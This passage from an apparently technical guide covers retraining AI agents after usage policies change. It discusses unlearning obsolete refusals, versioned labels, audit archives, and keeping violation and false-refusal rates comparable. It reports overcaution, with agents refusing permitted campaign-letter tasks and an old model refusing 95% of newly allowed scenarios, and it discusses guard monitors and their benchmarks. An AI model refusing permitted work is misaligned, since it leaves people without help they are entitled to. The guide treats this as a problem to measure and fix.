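The first term is the loss on behavior the developer wants to keep. Subtracting the second term raises the loss on the old refusals, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. This pushes the model away from refusing but doesn't specify whether it should write the letters, ask about the data or do something else. It could also weaken similar refusals that are still correct. Researchers developed unlearning mainly to remove knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text. Its use on refusals that a policy change has made obsolete remains a proposal.

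When a rule is loosened, it makes sense to train on counterexamples first and then use the corrected pool for the next full training run. If the agent still refuses permitted tasks after one round of counterexamples, or has started to help with prohibited ones, the developer should go back to the checkpoint instead of adding more corrections.

A stricter rule needs the opposite check, which is whether the agent has started refusing lawful work. Safeguards differ widely in how many false refusals they cause. In the *MirrorGuard* tests, a conventional monitor caused about four times as many as the new system.

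### Several label versions in one pool

A new label shouldn't overwrite the old one. For a run in which the agent wrote honest, targeted letters with properly obtained data, the history might look like this:

| Valid from | Source | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2025 | Anthropic usage policy, ban on campaign targeting | Violation | Superseded |
| November 12, 2026 | Anthropic usage policy, no matching ban found | No violation | Current |

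The program that assembles a training set should select the labels that will be valid when the model is released. If it mixes labels from the old and new rules, the model trains on contradictory examples, as it does when records are missing their jurisdiction labels. A guard model could take the policy date as input, but most agents only need the current rule.

Older labels can remain valid under a new policy version. Anthropic's four bullets on sexually explicit content, for example, have the same wording in the June 2024 and November 2026 texts. When a program finds that a clause and any definitions it relies on are identical, it can add the new version to the tag without another review. Where the wording differs, a reviewer should check whether the label still applies. Otherwise, the team would either recheck all 50,000 trajectories or trust labels that nobody has compared with the new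 text.

### Keeping an archive for audits

Suppose a campaign complains that on October 20, 2026, an agent refused to write targeted letters. An auditor can check whether the refusal followed the rules only if the developer kept the policy in force that day. To find out why the agent refused, the auditor also needs to know which model was running, which dataset trained it and which labels that dataset used. Retired examples should therefore stay in an archive that training scripts can't read.

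The developer should also save a dated copy of each source text. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, but OpenAI's help article on campaigning shows only the number of days since its last update. ConductAtlas also stores a hash with each capture, which is a short code calculated from the file. Altering the file changes the code, so a matching hash shows that the copy is unchanged, although not that the capture was complete. The Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen, which collects the policies of major platforms and generative AI services, offers an independent copy for comparison.

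Privacy law may require the developer to delete a trajectory that contains real people's data. The archive can then keep only the trajectory's identifier, the dates and the reason for deletion.

### Keeping scores comparable

After a category changes, its old and new violation rates measure different things. Suppose a test set has 100 campaign scenarios, all prohibited under the old definition sheet. The new sheet permits 60 of them and still prohibits 40. The developer runs the old and retrained models on all 100 and scores the results under both sheets:

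| Measure | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, old sheet | 5% | 56% |
| Violation rate, new sheet | 5% | 5% |
| False refusal rate, new sheet | 95% | 10% |

A chart that compared the old model under the old sheet with the new model under the new sheet would show 5% both times and hide the improvement in refusals. If someone forgot to update the sheet, the retrained model would look far more dangerous. The developer should publish all three rows for the first release after a change and mark a break in any longer chart. The held-out scenarios must stay the same for this comparison.

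*AgentDoG 1.5* keeps results comparable by fixing its three top-level dimensions (risk source, failure mode and harm). When it covers a new kind of agent, it changes only the leaf categories, either adding one or sharpening the meaning of an existing one. An added category is easier to chart because it has no earlier counts that could mislead readers. A sharpened category keeps its name but counts different runs, so it needs a version number.

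Test sets can also differ in difficulty even when the top levels are fixed. In the paper's benchmark for OpenClaw agents, 59% of the trajectories are unsafe, compared with 50% in its Codex benchmark. A guard that flagged every run would score nine points higher in accuracy on the OpenClaw benchmark.
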